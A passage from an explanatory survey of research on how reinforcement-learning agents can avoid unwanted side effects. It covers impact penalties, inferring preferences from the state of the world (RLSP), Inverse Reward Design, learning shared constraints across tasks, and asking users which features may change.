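This form gives the agent a reason to take the customer's sushi, interference that a baseline is meant to prevent. Krakovna and colleagues' two-state example implies that the agent interferes whenever F(uneaten) is greater than (1 − γ) · F(eaten). With γ = 0.99, tasks that need an eaten dish would have to be at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need an uneaten one for the agent to leave the customer alone. In their experiments, the agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. When a neural network estimated the values, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode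 without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

Krakovna and colleagues made all future tasks equally likely, but they suggest learning F from human feedback. If people often request tasks that involve vases and never tasks that involve rubbish, the agent could learn to take better care of the vases. Engineers would still need evidence about how likely people are to request tasks that involve vases, but this may be easier to collect than evidence about everything people value.

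### Preserving what other people can do

AUP and the future-task method both measure the agent's own abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (2021), argue that this is the wrong measure in a place that several people share. At the end of a run, their agent gets an additional reward of

α · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

where s′ is the final state. Each V gives the total reward that somebody who uses the place afterwards could expect from there, P(V) is the probability that V is the right one, and α is a "caring coefficient".

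They tested this in a small simulated kitchen, where one agent prepares food and another uses the kitchen afterwards. The table shows how many extra steps each agent needed compared with starting from the original kitchen and acting only for itself. The learning agent's number comes first, followed by the next user's.

| Situation | No extra reward | Preserves its own abilities | Considers the next user |
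|---|---|---|---|
| An open fridge spoils the ingredients | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The next user has an allergy | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| The next user is shorter and needs the salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The next user needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

An agent that preserves its own abilities closes the fridge, because it might want the ingredients itself. But it wipes the counter only when the next user needs it disinfected, and it may put the salt on a high shelf that only it can reach easily, like the robot that shelved the vase in the previous section. Considering the next user adds at most one step here.

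The last row shows that the reward can also make the agent helpful, since the agent turns on an oven it doesn't need. Such help isn't always welcome. In a larger world with a high caring coefficient, the first agent lost so much reward by carrying materials for the second that their average reward fell. In another, an agent that gave a lot of weight to one person's garden lost 50 points by building a fence around it, and the fence forced a third agent to take a longer route. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then gains nothing by improving on the starting state, so it has less reason to interfere.

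The experiments gave the agent the correct V, or a short list of candidates. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address where a realistic distribution would come from, and they warn that a bad one could lead to more side effects. An engineer who knows what the next user will want to do in the kitchen has already solved much of the problem that the general penalty was supposed to let them avoid.

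### When preserving options is the wrong thing to do

Breaking something can also be the right choice. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a small grid world based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. Their agent gets reward only for reaching a goal quickly, and a vat stands in the way. The penalty is the average loss in attainable utility across random reward functions. It is similar to AUP's penalty but doesn't count gains.

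The penalty worked well when the vat was empty. The vat survived in 99.5% of episodes with the penalty, compared with 3.8% without it. When a person was trapped inside, the agent without the penalty smashed the vat as a shortcut and accidentally freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. The agent with the penalty freed the person in 0.3% of episodes and left the vat intact in the rest.

When the random goals are computed only from the agent's position, the penalty counts what the agent loses by smashing the vat but not what the trapped person gains. Tong and colleagues fixed this by also computing the goals from the trapped person's position. Someone in a vat can attain very little, so smashing it produces a large gain, and the agent then freed the person in 99.8% of episodes. It still spared the empty vat in 99.2%. The agent could estimate how bad it is to be in a vat only because it had climbed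 into one during training and got stuck. The method therefore works best when other people's limits resemble the agent's own, unlike those of the cook with the allergy.

### Larger agents

Recent proposals for larger systems mostly keep AUP's comparison with doing nothing and change what is compared. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the penalty to agents that can't observe the whole state, by comparing the auxiliary rewards they expect given their beliefs before and after an action. It ranks low impact fourth of five aims, below deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and above the task. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can make up for violating a higher aim. This removes the need to balance λ against the task. But it seems to bring back the omelette problem, because an agent that ranks low impact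 strictly above its task should prefer leaving the eggs unbroken to making the omelette.

The paper proves theorems and reports no experiments with AUP. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring impact as a distance between the model's internal representations, and lists agents that use tools for several hours as an open problem.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the attainable utilities with scores from other models and adjusts λ automatically after each observed violation. Using these scores makes the penalty much easier to compute, but the penalty then protects only what the scoring models detect.

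Agents that work through software tools can also have simpler safeguards. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system called POLAR, which blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse. It also describes the Model Context Protocol, an interface between models and tools that lets a provider label a tool as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. A tool's label stays the same however the agent uses it, so it doesn't distinguish deleting a temporary file from deleting somebody's only copy of a thesis. Attainable utility could in principle distinguish them, since losing the thesis rules out many more future tasks, but someone would first have to estimate those tasks' values on a real computer.

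## Third view: infer what people want preserved from the state of the world

In their general form, relative reachability and AUP protect a heap of rubbish as carefully as a vase, because neither uses evidence about what people value. The third view is that a robot can get some of this evidence by observing its surroundings before it starts work, because people have usually arranged them roughly to their liking. Amodei and colleagues took this as a reason to leave things alone in general, while Shah and colleagues use it to infer which things people want left alone.

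AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a room with an elaborate house of cards. Anyone who walks in will be careful not to knock it down, even if they have never been in that situation, because somebody obviously put a lot of effort into building it. An unbroken vase is a less striking example, but if people often walk past it, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

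### Five trips past a vase

Suppose a vase stands in a busy hallway and is still whole after the owner, Alice, has made five trips. The robot starts with even odds on whether she cares about it. If she cares, she always walks around it. If she is indifferent, she breaks it on half of her trips, so the probability that it survives all five is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. The probability that she cares is now

1 / (1 + 1/32) = 32/33, or about 97%

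If none of Alice's routes go near the vase, it survives whether or not she cares about it. Both hypotheses predict an intact vase equally well, so the odds stay even when the robot sees one.

The answer depends heavily on how often an indifferent person would break the vase. If that happened on one trip in 20, five trips would raise the probability to only 56%, and Alice would have to make 68 trips before the robot was as confident as in the first case. The robot therefore needs to know how people move around and how easily vases break.

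### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

Shah and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that Alice has been acting for T steps and that the robot sees only the final state, s₀. It also assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights θ, and that she picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward she can expect after that action. Under this model, she acts almost at random when little is at stake and nearly always chooses the best action when a lot is.

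The likelihood of the observed state is a sum over every past that ends in it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_past p(s₋T) · Π_t π(a_t | s_t, θ) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here p(s₋T) is the probability of the starting state, π is the probability that Alice takes an action, and P is the probability that the action leads to the next state. RLSP looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely, with a bell-curve prior centered on zero. It improves the weights step by step, using the gradient

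∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_past p(past | s₀, θ) · ∇ ln p(past | θ)

The second factor is the gradient that inverse reinforcement learning would use if the robot had watched that past as a demonstration. RLSP averages these gradients, giving more weight to pasts that are more probable given s₀ and the current θ. If actions have no random effects, the gradient for one past is simply

(feature totals in that past) − (feature totals expected from the same start if Alice's weights were θ)

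A feature's weight goes up if the feature is more common in the pasts that could have led to the observed state than the current weights predict, and down if it is less common.

Suppose that on each trip through the hallway, Alice chooses between two equally good routes, one of which goes through the vase. With a vase weight of zero, the model predicts that she takes that route half the time, but if the vase is still whole, she must have avoided it every time. If we treat each trip as a separate choice, each one pulls the weight down by 0.5, as a comparison favoring the whole vase did in the earlier example. Five trips give a pull of 2.5, and with a squared penalty of θ²/2, which is equivalent to a bell-curve prior with a variance of 1, the weight settles at about −1.18, more than enough to make the robot go around the vase.

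Without the prior, the weight would fall without limit, because a stronger dislike of broken vases always explains an intact vase slightly better. The evidence therefore shows the direction of the preference, and the prior largely determines its strength.

Listing every possible past would take too long. With five possible actions and ten steps, there are almost 10 million action sequences. RLSP avoids this by working through the steps in order and keeping running totals for each state, but it still has to list all the states.

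Jeon and colleagues later proposed a different formula, which treats the present state as something people chose from all possible states. It puts the average reward of the pasts that lead to a state inside the exponential, instead of adding up the probabilities of those pasts. This makes a large difference in the hallway, although they describe the result as almost the same as the original. If Alice is indifferent, every average is zero, so a whole vase and a broken one are equally likely however many trips she has made. The robot's confidence that she cares could then never exceed 67%.

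### Combining the inferred reward with the task

A robot that maximized only the inferred reward would usually do nothing, since RLSP assumes that Alice's efforts led to s₀ and so tends to give that state a very high reward. Shah and colleagues therefore add the task reward:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

θ_Alice holds the inferred weights, θ_spec holds the weights someone specified for the task, and λ sets how much the task counts.

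The two rewards tend to conflict. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes chores as ways people want their house to differ from how it is now, but the inferred reward mostly favors keeping the house as it is. The inferred reward may also include Alice's own errands, so if she was walking to the black door, the robot may be rewarded for going there too.

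Shah and colleagues suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from what she was trying not to disturb, and adding only the second part to the task reward. Comparing several people in the same environment might make this possible, since their tasks would differ but they would all want to keep the vase whole. Shah and colleagues did not test this.

### Six tests

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the specified reward usually leaves out something Alice wants. They compared it with an agent that had only the task reward, one that also had a penalty for any change in the features, and one that used relative reachability as its penalty. For each method that added a term to the task reward, they tuned how heavily that term was weighted against the task reward. The table shows results for the case where the robot knows where Alice started.

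| Environment | Task reward only | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Apples | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Batteries, easy | Pass | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes if the penalty is small | Pass |
| Batteries, hard | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Far-away vase | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

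In the first environment, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight because Alice had walked past the vase without breaking it. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, since most routes to her door cross a carpet. When the robot wasn't given her starting position, RLSP accounted for more possible routes, and the carpet's weight fell to almost zero.

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The agent penalized for changed features broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, which changes regardless of what Alice wants, but gave broken trains a negative weight.

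In the apple world, the specified reward is zero everywhere. The robot sees two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started. RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket, so the robot picks more. Neither penalty gives an agent any reason to pick apples.

### Why RLSP uses the battery

In the battery world, the toy train stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery. The world starts with two batteries and nobody replaces them, so using one is irreversible. The task reward covers both reaching the purple door and keeping the train running in the easy version, but only reaching the door in the hard version.

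Both penalties count the used battery as damage. In the easy version, the robot still uses the battery if the penalty is small enough. Unlike the penalties, RLSP takes into account that one battery is already gone and the train is running, so Alice must have made the same irreversible change herself. RLSP therefore treats that change as something she wants, and the robot delivers the second battery in both versions. This is the strongest result for the third view, because RLSP can distinguish a wanted side effect from an unwanted one without anyone describing either.

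The inferred reward is partly wrong, though. A wish for a running train and a dislike of batteries would lead to nearly the same observed state, so RLSP infers some of each. A robot with that reward might throw batteries away in a house without a toy train.

In the hard version, the robot also has to take on a job that nobody gave it, so no side-effect penalty could succeed there. Shah and colleagues doubt that taking on such jobs is always desirable, because a robot may pursue the inferred task instead of the one Alice set.

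### Why it breaks the far-away vase

In the last environment, the vase is on the robot's path but far from the shortest path between Alice's starting point and her door. Alice wouldn't have broken it whether or not she cared about vases, so RLSP gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walks through the vase. Both penalties protect the vase because they don't depend on where Alice walked.

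This zero is the same kind as the zeros for features that nobody tested. RLSP can protect things that people leave out of comparisons and instructions, but only if people's ordinary behavior put those things at risk. If an owner locks a vase in a cabinet because it is precious, RLSP won't protect it unless the robot's model includes the effort of locking it away.

If the robot doesn't know where Alice started and treats every starting state as equally likely, it avoids the far-away vase. She might have started at the purple door, and the shortest route from there would have taken her through the vase. In the hallway example, if there were an even chance that Alice's route passed the vase, the probability that she cares would rise from 50% to 66%. Not knowing where she started improves the robot's behavior here because it considers trips she never made. It would lose this caution if it learned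 where she had really been.

The results also depend on T, the number of steps the robot assumes Alice has taken. If T is too small, the robot learns little about what she wants. If T is too large, it still learns what not to break, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that she was careful with it. But it gets worse at learning tasks, because picking only two apples in 100 steps would mean she didn't want apples much. In these tests, a wrong T at worst left the robot behaving about as it would have with the task reward alone.

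### From hand-made features to learned ones

Shah and colleagues called their assumptions unrealistic. The robot was given hand-made features, including one for broken vases, and an exact model of how every action changes the world. If that model left out the fact that dust settles by itself, for example, the robot might infer from a dusty vase that Alice likes dust.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced some of these parts with neural networks. Their version, Deep RLSP, doesn't need to list the states. One network guesses which action led to the present state, and another guesses what the state was before that action. By applying them repeatedly, the algorithm can sample a past by running backwards. Each update of the weights then has three steps:

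1. Simulate backwards from the observed state and add up the features along the way.
2. Simulate forwards from where those paths end, with a person who acts on the current weights, and add up the features again.
3. Change the weights in proportion to the difference.

Suppose the current weights reward broken vases. The backward paths have to end in the observed state, so they contain a whole vase, but the person breaks it in the forward paths. This difference lowers the weight on broken vases.

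An autoencoder produces the features by turning each state into 30 numbers, which is more than the state itself contains. The reward is still a weighted sum of these features. If a network learned the features and the reward together from one state, it could give that state a reward of 1 and every other state 0.

Lindner and colleagues first repeated the grid-world tests with the hand-made features, and Deep RLSP behaved like the original. They also tried a shortcut that ignores the past and rewards the robot for keeping the features similar to those of the observed state. The shortcut failed in the room with the vase because the feature was the number of broken vases, which was zero, so its weight was zero. It would probably have worked with the number of whole vases instead.

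They then tried learned features on simulated bodies. They trained an agent on the true reward, took a single state from its behavior, and tested whether each method could recover the behavior from that state. The last column shows GAIL, a standard imitation method that also saw the agent's action and the state that followed. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Stay similar to the state | GAIL |
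|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hop, run ends after a fall | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hop, falls cost points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

A single state is enough to get a simulated body running, which is impressive. But the shortcut beat Deep RLSP in four of the five rows, so simulating the past seems to have added little in those tasks. It mattered more for unusual skills. From one state of a body balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, while the shortcut produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder, and Deep RLSP came close to it only with 50 states.

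Errors in the backward networks build up quickly. Pasts of up to 10 steps worked best, and results were worse with up to 30. For the balancing and jumping skills, training a new agent on the learned reward for longer also made its behavior worse, a common sign that the reward is only roughly right.

Deep RLSP still needs a simulator that can run the world forwards. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model, the results didn't carry over to the actual environment. They also never tested learned features on side effects. They used learned features only for the simulated bodies, where there was nothing to break, and the grid worlds with vases used hand-made features. The experiments therefore don't show whether an autoencoder would produce a feature that changes when a vase breaks, or whether RLSP would give that feature the right weight.

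### When the present state is misleading

RLSP assumes that one person produced the present state and that it reflects what that person wants. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that inferred he preferred the mess would preserve it. Most real spaces are also shared, and the people in them limit what one another can do, so the resulting state may not be what any of them would have chosen.

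People also want some things preserved that they never worked to preserve. For example, RLSP would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because it isn't there as a result of anything they did. Shah and colleagues, who give this example, consider the problem minor for household robots but potentially important for more capable systems.

### Later work

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed two of the original assumptions. Its method doesn't require us to know how long the person has been acting, and the person may still be partway through the task. Like Deep RLSP, it samples pasts backwards from the observed state, but it ends each one at a random length and corrects for this when weighting the samples. It needed about 10 samples per possible goal, while an earlier method used more than 300,000 in a similar small world.

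The method's conclusions agreed well with the judgments of 200 people. In one task, somebody had been spelling a word with letter blocks and had to leave before finishing. Participants judged which word it was and which blocks the person had touched. The results support the claim that people can work out a good deal about the past from a single scene. However, the method chooses from a list of possible goals and doesn't estimate how much anybody would mind a side effect.

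Robotics researchers have also used existing arrangements to work out where people want things put away. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people arrange household objects in simulated pantries, fridges and other places. They then tested whether programs could put the remaining objects where each person had put them. *ConSOR* (2023), a method that uses only the objects already in place, got 37% right in familiar environments and 31% in new kinds of environment. A method that also uses a language model and the person's earlier arrangements got 59%. The language model's general knowledge probably accounts for part of this gap, but a single scene leaves much about a person's preferences undetermined.

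These programs don't simulate how each object got where it is. *ConSOR* assumes that the objects already there match the user's intended scheme. Ramachandruni and Chernova warn that their method is sensitive to accidents, such as a coffee mug that somebody left in the fridge.

For language-model agents, the state of the world includes files, calendars and settings. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which the user's request had unstated requirements that an agent could discover by exploring a simulated environment. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. The best model tested in February 2026, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. This figure doesn't show how often ordinary requests go wrong, because the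 researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Only 56 of the scenarios were about irreversible harm. Unlike RLSP, the agents also didn't have to infer preferences from traces of past behavior. An agent that already knows people value their only copy of a file only has to check for a backup.

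## Fourth view: stay uncertain about untested features and ask people

RLSP breaks the far-away vase because it infers a weight near zero for something that Alice's behavior never put at risk. The fourth view is that a robot should instead treat such a weight as unknown, plan for the possibility that vases matter a lot, and ask a person when the answer would change its plan.

### Inverse Reward Design

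*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to handwritten rewards. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward leaves out lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through any lava it meets.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume that she had a particular training environment in mind, and that she is more likely to write a reward if it produces behavior there that she really likes:

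P(θ̃ | θ) = exp(β θ·Φ(θ̃)) / Σ_θ′ exp(β θ·Φ(θ′))

Here θ holds the weights that reflect what she wants, and θ̃ holds the weights she wrote down. Φ(θ̃) lists the feature totals a robot collects in the training environment when it maximizes the written reward. The sum is over every reward θ′ she could have written, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards.

If the training environment has no lava, the written reward gives no evidence about the true weight on lava, so the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start. It becomes less uncertain about the weight on grass, because different weights on grass lead to different routes in training.

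The sum takes a lot of computation, since the robot has to solve a planning problem for every possible reward. One approximation uses a random sample of rewards. In the other, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as though Alice had demonstrated that behavior β times.

To choose a path, the robot draws several possible sets of weights from its belief and picks the path that does best under the least favorable set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results when the robot looked for the least favorable set separately at each step. A single set then has to give a low reward to only one kind of terrain, not all of them at once.

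### Terrain that the designer never saw

The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava, but the designer gave it a random weight. A robot that used Inverse Reward Design reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally sometimes drove through it.

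A harder version had no lava feature. Each kind of terrain produced 50 noisy sensor numbers, and the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples each of dirt, grass and the target. This reward gave lava an arbitrary value. The cautious robot still did about as well as before, because many sets of weights on the 50 numbers give the familiar terrains similar values but give lava very different ones. That is encouraging for a vase that has no feature of its own, as long as it produces distinct sensor readings.

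In another version, the sensor numbers went through a classifier that recognized only the three familiar terrains. Both robots did worse with it because it could easily label a patch of lava as the target.

The robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unfamiliar giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expected the robot would eventually need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

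A more serious objection is that the method treats the written reward as reliable in the environment where the designer tested it. Suppose the test room had a vase on the shortest path, driving through it saves 1 unit of reward, and the designer could have written a vase weight of 0 or −10. The designer wrote 0. If the true weight were −10, writing 0 would be a terrible choice, and its probability would be only 0.00012 when β is 1. If the true weight were 0, the probability would be 0.73. A robot that initially assigned a 5% probability to the vase mattering would lower it to about 1 in 110,000.

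That conclusion is reasonable if the designer watched the tests and saw the vase break. But a designer who only checked whether the robot reached the target would have written the same reward. Inverse Reward Design therefore works best for things that were absent from the tests, and it can make a robot more confident that damage is acceptable when the damage happened during the tests but the designer didn't notice it.

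### Why uncertainty alone does not make an agent careful

The robot avoids lava in these experiments because it plans for the worst case. Uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent careful if it maximizes expected reward. When the reward is a weighted sum, a path's expected reward equals its reward under the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning with the expectation would therefore leave out all the uncertainty they had computed.

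Suppose again that driving through a vase saves 1 unit and that the weight on the broken vase counts once. The table compares this shortcut with going around the vase, which scores 0.

| Belief about the vase's weight | Mean weight | Expected gain from the shortcut | Worst-case gain | Expected gain if the robot can ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 (95%) or −10 (5%) | −0.5 | +0.5 | −9 | +0.95 |
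| +10 (50%) or −10 (50%) | 0 | +1 | −9 | +5.5 |
| 0 (80%) or −10 (20%) | −2 | −1 | −9 | +0.8 |

In the second row, a robot that maximizes expected reward breaks the vase for a gain of 0.5, while a robot that judges by the worst case goes around it. In the third row, the robot is extremely uncertain, but its belief is centered on zero, so if it maximizes expected reward, it behaves exactly as if it were sure the vase didn't matter.

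So if the robot has to act on its current beliefs, its caution must come from risk aversion or from a lopsided prior that gives untested features a mean weight below zero. A slightly lopsided prior is sometimes enough. A 1% chance that the weight is −10 gives a mean of −0.1, which sent the robot around the vase in this report's first example.

Worst-case planning has the problem that it doesn't account for how likely the bad outcome is. It gives −9 in the last three rows of the table, whether the probability is 5% or 50%, and it would still give −9 at one in a million. When the robot samples its weights, its caution also depends on how many samples it draws. For a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 10 samples averages about −1.5 and the lowest of 1,000 about −3.2.

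The engineer also needs a reference point for measuring the worst case, much as an impact penalty needs a baseline. Without one, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show, a robot choosing between two options will pick one whose features are all zero unless the other is better under every possible set of weights. They tried three reference points: the starting state, the typical feature totals from training, and the other available paths. The training totals worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

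The last column of the table shows the effect of letting the robot ask someone and get a correct answer before it acts. In the second row, asking raises the expected gain from 0.5 to 0.95, so it is worthwhile if the question itself reduces the gain by less than 0.45. In the third row, asking raises the expected gain from 1 to 5.5. The robot therefore has a good reason to ask, even though a belief centered on zero gives it no reason to be careful. For this reason, a robot like the one built by Merker and colleagues would benefit from recording which weights are unknown, even when their means are zero.

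Asking does not replace caution when the danger is unlikely. If there is only a 0.1% chance that the weight is −10, the answer is worth 0.009 units, so the robot will break the vase without asking.

### Combining sources that disagree

The robot can also become uncertain when two sources of evidence conflict. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give the example of a different Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always picks cake. One method might confidently infer from her words that she prefers toast, while another confidently infers from her behavior that she prefers cake. Bayes' rule handles this badly, because every candidate reward makes one of the two observations very unlikely.

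Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, produces a spread of rewards between the two:

1. Pick a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs, in which a share b comes from an agent that maximizes the first reward and the rest from an agent that maximizes the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the whole set.
4. Repeat with new values of b.

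Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that, measured by the true reward, an agent following any reward in this spread does at least as well as one following the worse of the two original rewards.

They then changed attainable utility preservation so that the agent protects the goals it might turn out to have. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ · E_r[max(Q_r(s, no-op) − Q_r(s, a), 0)]

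where E_r is the average over the possible rewards. The penalty applies only when the agent chooses an action and is not part of the reward it plans with. The agent can therefore start on a plan with a large impact and pause just before the step that would rule out a goal, which gives it time to learn more.

In a small simulated kitchen, flour can become either pasta or dough, dough can become either cake or toast, and no step can be undone. One source gives cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the other gives cake 0 and toast 3, and both give pasta 1. The main method makes dough, since neither source would lead an agent to make pasta. A more cautious variant allows each weight to come from either source, so cake and toast could both be worth 0. It leaves the flour alone because pasta might be the best choice. Which behavior is right depends on how much one trusts the sources.

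This can protect a vase when the sources disagree about it, for example when the instruction omits the vase but the state of the room suggests that someone has been avoiding it. It doesn't help if both sources lead the agent to break the vase. In the main method, every reward in the spread then leads the agent to break it, so the agent has no uncertainty about whether to do so.

### Rewards shared across tasks

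An engineer could build a lopsided prior by guessing that broken vases are bad, but a robot could also learn this from how people do other tasks. Someone will avoid breaking things whether they are carrying plates, mopping floors or taking out the rubbish.

*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) splits the reward into a known part for each task and an unknown "common-sense" part shared by all tasks. For a household robot, the shared part would cover handling delicate objects with care, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. The learner adjusts one network for the shared part until the two parts together distinguish expert behavior from its own agents' behavior on every task.

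They tested this on a simulated robot arm with two simple kinds of shared behavior, moving at a target speed and using actions of a target size. The experts were trained agents, so the researchers knew the true shared reward. With 60,000 demonstrations of a single task, the learner's own agent copied the expert well, but the learned reward for speed had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. A new agent trained from scratch on that reward didn't learn the behavior, even on the same task with the same target.

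Training on five target positions within one task helped only with that task. New agents reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed at new positions, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. When the training data covered six tasks with five targets each, the correlation on an unseen task rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. The table shows how agents behaved on the unseen task.

| Agent | Speed (target 0.8) | Action size (target 3) |
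|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true shared reward | 0.81 | 2.95 |
| Trained on the learned shared reward | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Trained on the task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 |

The agents with the learned reward still completed the task in at least about 99% of attempts. These results support learning from varied tasks. But speed and action size are much easier to learn than a concern for vases, because every step of every demonstration provides evidence about them, while a vase provides evidence only when breaking it would have helped.

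The method also needs a lot of data. The researchers used 10,000 demonstrations per task, which would take a person about 83 hours at 30 seconds per demonstration.

### Constraints shared across tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for learning a shared constraint instead of a shared reward. For example, whether you ask a friend to make toast or wash the dishes in your kitchen, you expect them not to break your plates. The learner is given the reward for each task, so it can compute what an agent optimizing only that reward would do. If the expert passed up a faster route that would have broken plates, then breaking plates is probably forbidden.

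In each round, the algorithm trains an agent for each task to maximize reward under the current constraint, then changes the constraint to penalize whatever those agents do more than the experts. With only one task, this tends to forbid everything the expert didn't happen to do.

Kim and colleagues showed the problem in a simulated maze with walls that the agent could pass through for a penalty. The ten tasks each had a different combination of start and goal. A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them didn't work either. When the learner used all ten tasks together, it recovered roughly the right walls.

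Recovering a constraint exactly would take far more evidence. Their proof requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must reduce the expert's reward in each case. The room with ten vases, 100 squares and five possible actions would require 512,000 policies.

They also prove a weaker but more practical result. If future tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, a limited number of training tasks is enough to make the agent nearly as safe as the experts on average. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of tasks in their bound. Because the result covers only the average, it gives little assurance about a rare task that takes the robot past a vase for the first time.

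Other methods treat untested states differently. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents an earlier method that looks for paths that would have scored better on the task than the demonstrated ones. A good demonstrator would have taken such a path if it were safe, so these paths must be unsafe. The method recovers a part of the forbidden region that is guaranteed to be correct, and a vase that no better-scoring path touched stays outside that part. Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 method by David Lindner and others that instead treats all unseen behavior as unsafe. It doesn't require the demonstrators' rewards, but the robot can only mix behavior it has already seen, which may be very inefficient for a new task.

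### Asking which features may change

In a list of open questions from a talk, Krakovna (2019) asked whether measuring side effects is useful, or whether agents can just learn to avoid them with people in the loop. One way to involve people is to ask them what the robot may change.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides features into free, locked and unknown. The robot may change free features and must not change locked ones. It treats unknown features as locked until the user gives permission, which amounts to a prior that strongly favors "locked". For instance, a household robot would leave a door closed because it doesn't know whether opening it would let the cat out.

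Asking about everything would be tedious, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch and could cross a carpet, move one of two boxes or open a door on the way. It never asks about a third box, because it wouldn't move that box even with permission.

The robot can then ask one question about at most k features, and it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose it may ask about only one of two carpets. Crossing the first would save 4 units and crossing the second would save 3. If it asks about the first, the worst outcome is that only the second is okay to cross, and it misses a saving of 3. If it asks about the second, it could miss a saving of 4, so it asks about the first.

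Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm found questions as good as an exhaustive search did, in much less time. Its advantage over a simpler method was largest when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few of them. A rough approximation of the algorithm can lead to less useful questions, but it can't make the robot less safe, because the robot still changes only what it has permission to change.

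They also discuss features that the robot may change if it restores them by the end. A robot could ask whether it may open a door if it closes the door afterward. This would handle the open-door example from the second view without anyone having to choose a baseline.

In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that starts with no safe plan and with a probability, for each feature, that the feature is free. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user.

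Suppose both routes to the switch cross the same carpet, and then one requires moving a box and the other opening a door. The carpet is free with probability 0.5, and the box and door each with probability 0.6. A robot that starts with the feature most likely to be free (the box or the door) asks 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the carpet, it asks only 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes.

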